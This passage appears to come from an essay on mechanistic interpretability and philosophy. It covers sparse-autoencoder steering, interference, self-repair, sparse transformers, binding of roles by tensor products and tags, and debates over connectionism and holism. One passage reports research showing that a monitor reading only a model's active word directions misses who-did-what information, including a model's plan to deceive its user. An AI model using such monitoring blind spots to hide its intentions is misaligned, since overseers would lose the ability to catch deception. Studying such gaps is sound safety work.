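The last row is the sum of the other two, so anyone who knows what each latent does alone can predict what they do together. But neither latent changes only one concept.

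The example also shows why a lack of selectivity is less serious for an atomist than a lack of additivity. Steering S at double strength while subtracting P changes science by 5 and sentiment by 0. When effects add up, researchers can cancel known side effects by combining directions, and could treat the combination as a better unit than either latent. Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations. Researchers would have to know all the side effects to construct one, and a real model has far more than four concepts.

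The near-perfect scores are narrower evidence for additivity than they appear. One of the three types of autoencoder works on the final layer, where the readouts also operate, so additivity there is almost automatic. The other two types work on a middle layer and are better evidence. The result is also about log-odds, not probabilities. If the log-odds start at 0 and two latents each raise them by 2, the first raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent and the second only from 88 to 98.

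Selectivity may also have been poor because researchers steered the wrong latents. The latents that best detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose latents by their influence on the readouts, the effects were larger but slightly less selective.

### When overlap matters

If overlap between directions causes the side effects, reducing that overlap might prevent them. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents while penalizing overlap between its directions. They inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, then lightly retrained the model around it on mathematical problems.

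Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for men's first names and swapped them for one another in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 tests. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The model solved about the same number of problems in both cases. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year.

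This is evidence that less overlap makes a swap more reliable, but the test is not very demanding because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the name has no bearing on the sum. A harder test would change a quantity and check that only the steps depending on it changed. The strongest penalty also did little to preserve the rest of the text. The altered solutions kept 77.3 per cent of the original wording, compared with 76.3 per cent without a penalty, and they kept less with milder penalties than with none.

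No penalty can remove all the overlap, because 65,536 directions have to share Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A direction's squared cosine similarities to the other 65,535 must add up, on average, to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. The overlap would be overwhelming if all the latents were active at once, but this autoencoder allows only 20 at a time.

Angles alone are therefore a poor measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose multiplying three quantities:

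interference = cosine similarity × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active

Two features with a similarity of 0.5 have no interference if they are never active together. Two features with a similarity of only 0.05 have an interference of 0.1 if they are active together in half of all inputs and the product of their strengths averages 4 in those inputs.

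Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders on Pythia 160M and tracked both the total overlap between feature directions and the interference between features. When the encoder and decoder were restricted to the same directions, total overlap rose during training while interference fell from its peak. Training apparently separated the directions that were often active together and let others overlap. In ordinary autoencoders, a good deal of interference remained, much of it between features that reinforced each other.

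Costa and Tolooshams measured how latents combine in the reconstruction, and they stress that they did not measure how latents affect the model's output. But their formula suggests a risk for steering. Steering activates a feature in texts where it would normally be absent, so it can combine two features whose overlap was harmless only because they never occurred together.

Overlap can also make a single connection misleading. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model as a very large set of direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the final E follows IN, but IN's strongest direct connection to the output favours "utions", which never follows IN in the training text.

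The model's output is the sum of three paths, each of which gives its highest score to a wrong continuation ("Mrs", "ely" or "ATION"). The letter E has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score. The contributions add up exactly, but the output can't be predicted from any one of them. When the researchers removed the 70 per cent of connections that least affected the output, the model's loss rose by only 0.01. However, the size of a connection poorly predicted whether it helped.

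### When other parts compensate

Researchers who remove a part to see what it does usually assume that the rest of the network will work as before. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over the removed layer's function, an effect called self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual heads in the model Pythia 1B, on a million tokens of text. It compares what a head contributes directly with what the model loses without it. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right word, but the score falls by only 0.5 when researchers replace the head's output with its output from another text. Other parts of the model must have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and removing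 them still made a noticeable difference.

Self-repair resembles the case where the output is the larger of a and b. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Self-repair is also an interaction, so the effects of interventions are not always additive. Mueller and colleagues strengthened latents for simple concepts, so their results may not apply to removing whole components.

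Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song. Permanent damage to the same region also disrupts the song, but only temporarily. The effect of sudden silencing therefore reflects the disturbance to other regions as well as what the silenced region does.

Removing parts together as well as separately can reveal how they depend on each other. When a mouse prepares a movement, a region on both sides of its brain is active. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the preparation period. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other. As in Simon's building, the modules are separate enough to study,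 but here the link between them matters even in the short run.

A network has far too many parts for anyone to test every combination. With 1,000 parts, there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Studying features one at a time is practical only if the effects of most combinations can be predicted from the effects of the individual features.

### Training networks to have separate parts

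An atomist could reply that existing networks are tangled because nobody trained them to be otherwise. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

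They then gave the models 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Removing the small circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

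Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers learned something about the complete model by studying one part of it.

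Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models can have both simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed both the computing power required and the limit on size as unsolved problems. The sparse models also didn't fully separate concepts, especially in harder tasks, where some concepts were spread over several nodes that had other functions too.

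A circuit that works alone may also work differently when the rest of the network is present. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller. He then searched for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, an absurd rule that the model had never learned. He found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. In other circuits, removing the rest of the network changed what a node meant. One node that had been positive for men's names became negative for women's.

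Bradley warned that if something else always accompanies A in an experiment, the experiment does not show that A could act alone. Drori's result raises the converse problem, that a part may behave differently alone than it does with other parts. Drori attributes this to the method for extracting circuits, not to sparse training itself.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest in place. A language model examined where the predictions changed and wrote a rule for when the weight mattered. The researchers accepted the rule if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

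| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, ordinary | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still follow no simple rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does.

Limiting how many neurons are active may take fewer resources than limiting how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons between attention steps, of which only 8 were active at a time. Labels for these neurons were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons. The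 researchers estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only 2.3 times as wide to keep performance the same. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as small for a large model trained on more than simple stories.

A successful sparse model would show that networks can have nearly separate parts, but it wouldn't show that the networks people use already do. To relate sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

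## How features combine into relations

A researcher who had a complete list of a network's features, and could change each one separately, would still need to know how they combine. "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" contain the same three words. Suppose a network represents Alice as (2, 1), Bob as (1, 3) and loving as (0, 2), and represents a sentence by adding them. Both sentences then have the activation (3, 6), so no later layer could recover who loves whom.

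This is the binding problem. It also arises in vision, where a blue circle beside a red square has the same colours and shapes as a red circle beside a blue square. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the term "binding information" for information such as which shape is blue.

Russell argued against the monists that a whole made up of two people is the same in either order, so a property of the whole can't determine which of them is taller. A sum of feature vectors has the same problem, because "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" have the same sum. Adding a feature for "someone here is the lover" doesn't help, because it adds the same vector to both sentences. The feature would have to be joined to Alice and not to Bob, and Bradley would ask what joins it. A further feature for the joining would just be another term in the sum.

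*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network might avoid this problem. Some use matrices or tensor products to give Alice a different vector in each role, while others link separate word positions by references.

### A separate feature for each role

The simplest solution is to have one feature for Alice as lover and another for Alice as beloved. "Alice loves Bob" is then the sum of Alice-as-lover and Bob-as-beloved, which differs from the sum of Bob-as-lover and Alice-as-beloved.

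Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that a language has far too many combinations of words and grammatical positions for each to have its own feature. This objection is weaker than it looks, because superposition leaves room for a great many features. Their own test sentences use 77 occupations, each of which can be subject or object, and 5 verbs, so they require 159 features instead of the 82 needed for one per word. More roles would require more features.

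A better objection is that if Alice's two directions have nothing in common, the network would have to learn everything about her twice, once as the lover and once as the loved. It also couldn't easily infer from "Carol loves Alice" and "Alice loves Bob" that Carol loves someone who loves Bob, because the inference depends on both sentences being about the same Alice. The idealists had the same difficulty with the man who is the father of b and the son of c.

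The two directions need not be unrelated, however. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that represents an ordered pair as

r = Ax + By

where x is the vector for the lover, y is the vector for the beloved, and A and B are fixed matrices. Each matrix works like a slot. Alice's two directions are different, but both come from one vector for Alice. A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably find both directions and list them as separate latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features.

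Echo features could mislead someone who wants to steer the network. Suppose that each word's activation contains its own vector plus an echo, a transformed copy of the previous word's vector. A readout for toxic language, trained at the ends of sentences, might pick up only the echo. Removing that direction everywhere would then leave the current word's toxicity untouched. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a plausible explanation of why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for controlling it, but they had not tested it.

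### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more general way to combine a thing, which he called a filler, with its role. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid. The two sentences become:

Alice loves Bob = Alice ⊗ lover + loves ⊗ relation + Bob ⊗ beloved

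Bob loves Alice = Bob ⊗ lover + loves ⊗ relation + Alice ⊗ beloved

The middle term is the same in both, so the example can leave it out. Let the role vectors be (1, 0) for lover and (0, 1) for beloved, and keep the earlier vectors for Alice and Bob. Each grid then has two columns:

| Sentence | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Alice loves Bob | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Bob loves Alice | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

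The grids differ, although the columns of each add up to (3, 4). Multiplying a grid by the lover vector, a step called unbinding, picks out its first column, which is Alice in one sentence and Bob in the other. With other role vectors, each column would mix the two fillers, but as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, multiplying by a suitable vector still recovers each filler exactly.

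A tensor product of two vectors is a grid of numbers, but a network's activation is a list, so researchers who look for tensor products in networks allow a linear map from the grid to the list. Each pair, such as Alice ⊗ lover, then becomes a single direction in the activation. A tensor product is therefore also a sum of role-specific features, with an added rule for calculating the direction for Alice as beloved from one vector for Alice and one for the role.

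McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks follow such a rule. They fitted a tensor-product formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network's behaviour stayed the same. They did this in OpenAI's GPT-OSS for six tasks, such as arithmetic and turning active sentences into passive ones. The replacement lowered average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

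They also edited single pairs. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Editing only the activations at a word's own position worked almost as well for changing the word's identity, but much less well for changing its role, because the activations at other words also encoded the role.

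These results don't yet rule out unrelated role-specific features, because a formula with enough freedom could learn a separate direction for every pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairs, for example without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject, and tested it on sentences containing those pairs. If a network stored each pair as an independent unit, the other pairs would give no information about the missing directions. Matching the leftover words to the leftover roles would then be guesswork, with a one in six chance of being right when there are three of each. The formula did clearly better than chance on all seven language models they examined, and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

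This is good evidence that the models reuse fillers and roles, at least for simple sentences and roles chosen by the researchers. It is less clear what the roles are. When the sentences varied in structure, roles based on word order fitted the activation at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. Alice comes last in both "Bob loves Alice" and "Bob is loved by Alice", so a model that records only her position has not yet distinguished the two. In the GPT-OSS tasks, though, roles specific to the task fitted best.

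### Tags that link words

Roles alone don't show which things belong together when a text contains two facts of the same kind. "Alice loves Bob and Carol loves Dave" has two lovers and two beloveds, and adding up the four pairs gives the same total as "Alice loves Dave and Carol loves Bob". Narrower roles, such as "lover in the first clause", can fix this, as can a shared tag on the things that belong together.

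Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such tags, which they call binding IDs. Their main example is a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. According to their hypothesis, the activations at the four important words are roughly

Alice + n₁, France + c₁, Bob + n₂, Thailand + c₂

where n₁ and c₁ are the tags of the first pair and n₂ and c₂ those of the second. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with Bob's. The tags for names and countries are different vectors, so they can also record which member of the pair is the resident and which is the place.

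To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts. They then used this difference to swap the tags in the language model LLaMA 30B without changing the names or countries.

| Tags swapped | Answers that match the original text |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| Countries only | 0–3% |
| Names only | 0–1% |
| Both | 97–99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When both sets were swapped, the two changes cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

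The tags also depend little on what they link. Feng and Steinhardt took texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, and replaced the tags with tags from a different task. Tags from a task about fruits gave 80 per cent accuracy and tags from one about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags. Tags from a task about biographies gave only 47 per cent, and in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

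Adding tags can solve a problem that addition created because a language model has a separate activation at each word position. If the network added the four activations together, the tags would be useless, since the total would contain both pairs of tags and all four words, with no record of which tag belonged to which word.

### How attention uses the tags

The model still has to compare the tags, and its attention heads do this when they match a later position against earlier ones to determine where to copy information from. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the vectors used for matching as roles, the copied information as fillers, and the strength of the match as the strength of the binding.

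Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama 3 70B keeps track of what characters in a story believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. The activation at the word for a drink also contains the marks of the character and container that go with it. When a question names a character and a container, attention matches their marks with those stored at the drink and retrieves the drink's own mark. A later step uses that mark to retrieve the word.

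In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues separated the mark from the word. In the original story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In a second story with new drinks, the right answer is tea, which comes first. They copied the activation at the last position from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation in those layers must have contained something like "the first drink", and the model retrieved the drink itself only later.

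Reference by order works well in short texts but not in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves pie" and swapped activations in a similar way. Order determined the answers near the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20 per cent of those in the middle. In the middle, the models relied more on two other methods: searching for the word named in the question and retrieving what is bound to it, and following a pointer directly to the answer.

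The pointer is necessary because attention only draws on the current and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea because "tea" comes later, so a search for tea at that position would fail. A formula that combined all three methods matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A formula using order alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

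So far the tags link things without identifying the relation between them. That is not enough when Sean comes from Phoenix but lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin but lives in Berlin. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B arrange such cities roughly in a grid, where one direction corresponds to the order of the people and another to the order of the relations. Moving an activation one step along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. The relation therefore has its own tag, which the model reuses for different people.

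### Whether the parallel with Bradley and Russell is only verbal

Unrelated role-specific features resemble the idealists' terms, which are altered by their relations. A network that used them would represent Alice as lover and Alice as beloved, but would have no representation of Alice apart from those roles. Tags are more like external relations, because Feng and Steinhardt could replace Alice's tag without changing which person the activation represented. In a tensor product, each pair of person and role has its own direction, but every pair that includes Alice uses the same vector for her.

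Whether loving Bob changes Alice cannot depend on how a language model stores the sentence, so these comparisons may seem like wordplay. A network could use detachable tags for "taller than" even if that relation is internal.

The comparisons are also inexact inside the network. An internal relation would have to be explained by Alice's nature, but nothing in her nature explains why she is the lover in this sentence. The feature "Alice as lover" has the relation built into it, so it doesn't reduce the relation to anything else. Tags aren't wholly external in Russell's sense either, because a tag is an extra component of Alice's activation, and whether two tags match depends only on the tags.

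Part of the parallel still holds, because Russell and the idealists also disagreed about whether we can identify a term apart from its relations. The answer affects what we can predict about a network's representations. If the network uses the same vector for Alice in every role, someone who has examined her only as a lover can predict how the network will represent her as beloved. They couldn't if the network used unrelated features for each role. The tests with missing pairs and borrowed tags mostly favour Russell on this narrower question. Retrieval that depends on the particular word in the question fits his view less well, because the link from Ann to pie then depends on Ann in particular.

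The networks also suggest an answer to Bradley's question about what joins a relation to its terms. The network joins a tag to Alice by adding the two at one word position, and an attention head joins tagged words by comparing them. These are operations, not further vectors in the sum, so they need nothing else to join them and the regress doesn't start. Russell could not explain how a relation relates its terms, but researchers can describe what the network does by pointing to its weights. However, an atomist can no longer rely on a list of active features alone, because the explanation also needs to include where the features are and what the weights do with them.

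### Whether a dictionary without binding could be complete

A dictionary could reconstruct activations well without a separate account of binding. Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders directly from tensor-product formulas, with one latent for every pair of filler and role. On simple sentences in six models, the autoencoders accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the activations. But a list of their latents would not reveal that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a vector. Someone who edited one of these latents to change what the model represents about actors could easily miss the other.

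Labels that mention only words or concepts leave out more. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a readable part of the activation that Anthropic researchers had described in July 2026, in which each direction corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary. Their sentences described one person doing something to another, such as a doctor treating a nurse. They tested whether a readout at the end of the sentence could be used to tell who did what, which guessing would get right half the time.

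| Part of the activation | Accuracy in three models |
|---|---|
| All of it | 98–99% |
| Everything except the readable part | 95–98% |
| The readable part | 57–59% |
| A random part of the same size | 59–64% |

A monitor that read only the active words would therefore miss nearly all the information about roles, even though the models contained it. Dawlah and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive a model.

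The readable part used at most 16 words at a time, and such word directions account for only a small share of the variation in activations, so it is not a full feature dictionary. But it has some relevance to binding, because in one of the three models, removing the ten most active word directions at a person's name reduced correct answers about roles from 99 to 74 per cent.

A larger dictionary might still have no single latent for "the one who acts". The successful readouts were specific to pairs of people. At the end of the sentence, even a readout of the entire activation failed on drivers and passengers if it had learned only from other pairs. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the readouts, but tensor products would lead one to expect it. Exchanging the roles of a doctor and a nurse changes the activation by

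(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. The direction of this change depends on who the two people are, so a linear readout for one pair need not work for another.

Autoencoders are also likely to miss tags. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that a tag may mean only that it differs from the other tags in the same text, so an autoencoder that looks for recurring directions might not find it. They call such hidden information "dark matter". The tags that Feng and Steinhardt found are more regular, because averaging them over many texts works. But even if an autoencoder found them, a researcher could not learn from a label such as "belongs to the second pair" which fact the model represents.

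Checking every feature may not be enough to make a model safe, because a dangerous fact may consist entirely of harmless features. With 1,000 people and 100 relations, there are 1,100 features to check but 100 million possible facts. Researchers can instead reconstruct facts as they occur by reading the features together with their bindings, as in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). This could help them monitor a model while it runs, but checking a list of features in advance would still not establish that the model is safe.

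## Whether a feature has a meaning apart from the rest of the network

Researchers who label a latent from the texts that activate it, without checking how later layers use it, rely on the monosemanticity assumption. This practice also fits Fodor's atomism about concepts.

A part of a network might get its meaning from its inputs, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also mentions outputs, training examples and other representations as possible sources. The choice matters even for very simple devices. A sensor that switches on at 60 degrees might turn off a water heater or set off a fire alarm. In the heater, its signal means that the water is hot enough, and in the alarm, that there is a fire. An atomist can answer that the signal means "above 60 degrees" in both devices, and that what each device does with it is a separate matter. That is a reasonable use of "meaning", but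 it makes labels less useful, because someone who knew only that the sensor responds to temperatures above 60 degrees could not predict what would happen if they switched it on by hand.

### What a latent responds to and what it does

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Smith says much the same of features, that their meaning is their use in the network. One example is his loop counter, which has a use but matches nothing in the texts.

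Smith's other example comes from his own work on grammar in small Pythia models. In "The keys that the man lost are here", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man", so the model must track whether the right noun is singular or plural. Smith found several latents that seemed to do this. But judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset, many seemed to represent something more specific, so a label based on those texts would have been too narrow. This was an informal observation, and an atomist could fix the problem by also reading texts that activate the latents weakly, though that would not help with the loop counter.

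In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between what latents respond to and what they do. They distinguish value-like latents, which carry fixed information such as which country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation on whatever the text supplies. For instance, a latent that helps the model copy an earlier word should make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another.

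They studied three types of autoencoder, each with 65,536 latents, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. To find pointer-like latents, they used four tasks that the model has to work out from the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt. They kept latents that were active in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, which left between 4 and 78 per task. On a task with made-up labels for groups of words, removing nine of these latents cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6 per cent on average. To find value-like latents, they searched for those needed to change a city's country without changing, say, its language.

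Hoang and colleagues then removed each latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. These changes lie along a single direction if the latent always has the same kind of effect, and in a space with few dimensions if it has a few kinds. The totals below combine the three autoencoders, count a latent once for each task, and leave out latents with too few measurable effects.

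| | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| Latents examined | 239 | 10,632 |
| Effects along one direction | 3 | 25 |
| Effects in a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |

Most of the others had scattered effects or fitted none of the patterns. So a researcher who knows what activates a latent can rarely expect one fixed effect from removing it. But the atomist can reasonably reply, at least for the value-like latents, that the word "France" can mean the same thing in sentences with very different consequences. Similarly, removing a latent for France might make "Japan" more likely in one text and "Spanish" in another without any change in what the latent represents. For pointer-like latents, the label has to describe an operation, such as "copy what came next last time". That role can be stable, but nobody could infer it from a list of words. These results come from one layer of one model, and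 most of the tasks were artificial.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1980s about connectionism, the theory that minds work like networks of simple units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionist networks contain representations but argued that these do not combine as words do in a sentence. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that in a sentence-like system, a complex symbol has simpler symbols as literal parts, and its content depends on theirs. Such a system works best if each part contributes the same content wherever it occurs.

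Smolensky, who later developed the tensor products described earlier, replied that connectionist representations do have parts, but that the parts change with their context. He imagined a network that represents a cup with coffee by activating units for small properties:

- upright container, curved porcelain surface, finger-sized handle
- hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid touching porcelain, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom

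An empty cup activates only the units in the first line. Subtracting these from the units for a cup with coffee leaves those in the second line, which should represent coffee but instead describe coffee in a cup. Subtracting the can from a can of coffee leaves something like burnt-smelling granules packed into a cylinder, and subtracting the tree from a coffee tree leaves beans hanging in the air. Smolensky thought that these representations of coffee have only a family resemblance, and therefore that a network's representations have constituents in an approximate sense.

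The example shows how a constituent could depend on its context, but it isn't evidence that constituents do. Smolensky chose properties such as "brown liquid touching porcelain", which already involve the cup, so the subtraction was bound to leave some of the cup behind. An atomist could treat the remainder as two features, one for coffee and one for liquid in a porcelain cup. Researchers can test whether a real network uses the same vector for coffee everywhere. The tensor-product experiments of McCoy and colleagues suggest that, at least in simple sentences, language models reuse one vector for a word across many roles.

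### Two networks and one extra belief

Smith takes a regress argument for tacit knowledge from Dennett. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting an inner picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move in the picture, and if that required another picture, the choice would never be made. At some point the player must just be disposed to move well. Likewise, the chess program AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, even though the program contains no explicit statement of the reason. Smith would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model, and his example shows only that a system can act on knowledge that is not explicitly stored anywhere in it.

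In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave an example small enough to inspect, starting from how we ordinarily think about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did. We therefore assume that beliefs are separate states, each of which can affect our reasoning on one occasion and not on another.

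Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same propositions and one more. The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra proposition, whereas a sentence added to an ordinary database has its own entry. Nearly every weight helped to store many propositions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced a particular answer.

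An advantage of mixing propositions together is that the network can generalize to new ones, which it could not do with sixteen separate records. The first network had learned that dogs have legs but had no training on whether cats do. It still classified "Cats have legs" as true, presumably because its other training propositions treated cats and dogs alike.

They concluded that if human memory worked like certain sorts of connectionist models, there would be no beliefs. Stich later described such models as incompatible with the ordinary conception of belief. Frances Egan objects to arguments of this kind in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary picture of tables and chairs, but nobody infers that there are no tables. Similarly, a network could have beliefs that correspond to none of its parts.

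Andy Clark, another philosopher, replied that networks should be compared by their activations rather than their weights. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English, ended up with different weights when it was trained from different starting values, but its activations still grouped letters and sounds in much the same way. Two networks can therefore be similar in ways that a list of their weights does not show.

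Ramsey, Stich and Garon admitted that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone discovered a hidden system of separate codes in such networks. Linear readouts and sparse autoencoders have since found many separable directions in networks whose weights look just as tangled. This seriously weakens the argument that a network has no separate parts if we cannot see them in its weights. It does not settle the question, because they had also considered the suggestion that beliefs are patterns of activation. An activation exists only while the network is processing an input, but most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. A direction for marsupials shows that the topic has come up, but not how the network stores the fact. A full reply would have to find separate parts in the weights.

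### If everything contributes to meaning

The most general argument against meaning in isolation comes from Quine, who argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that we never test a statement by itself. If a star is not where an astronomer predicted, the theory of its motion may be wrong, but so may the assumptions about the telescope or the atmosphere. If a statement's meaning consists in the experiences that would confirm or refute it, then only a whole body of theory has a meaning of its own, a view called holism about meaning.

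Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this kind of holism in *Holism* (1992). They argued that if everything a person believes contributes to what that person means, then two people who differ about anything share no concepts. If one neighbour knew that chocolate is bad for dogs and the other did not, they would have different concepts of a dog, so they could not disagree about dogs. Nor could anyone change their mind about something, since the new belief would be about something else. By the same reasoning, adjusting one weight in a network would change the meaning of every feature, so no label could remain accurate after further training.

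A holist can avoid this by counting only some connections as part of a feature's meaning. The meaning of a Tuesday feature might depend on the features for the other six days but not on the one for chocolate. The holist then has to explain which connections count, and Quine himself denied that any sharp line separates what belongs to a word's meaning from what merely happens to be true of the thing. Researchers can do somewhat better with networks because they can measure how much one feature depends on another, but they would find strong and weak dependence with no obvious place to draw the line. For most purposes they do not need a sharp line, just as Simon could call a building nearly decomposable without specifying how thick its walls must be.

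### Similar structure in different networks

Another answer is that two minds need only have similar concepts, not identical ones. Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts get their content from their positions relative to one another in activation space. Fodor and Lepore replied that any two things are similar in some respect. If the relevant respects are the axes of the space, and each axis is a neuron, two networks with different neurons share no axes.

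Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks without matching their neurons. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between each pair of activations within each network, and checked whether the two sets of distances agreed. Here is an invented example:

| Input | Network with two neurons | Network with three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
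| Cat | (2, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Lorry | (1, 5) | (5, 3, 1) |

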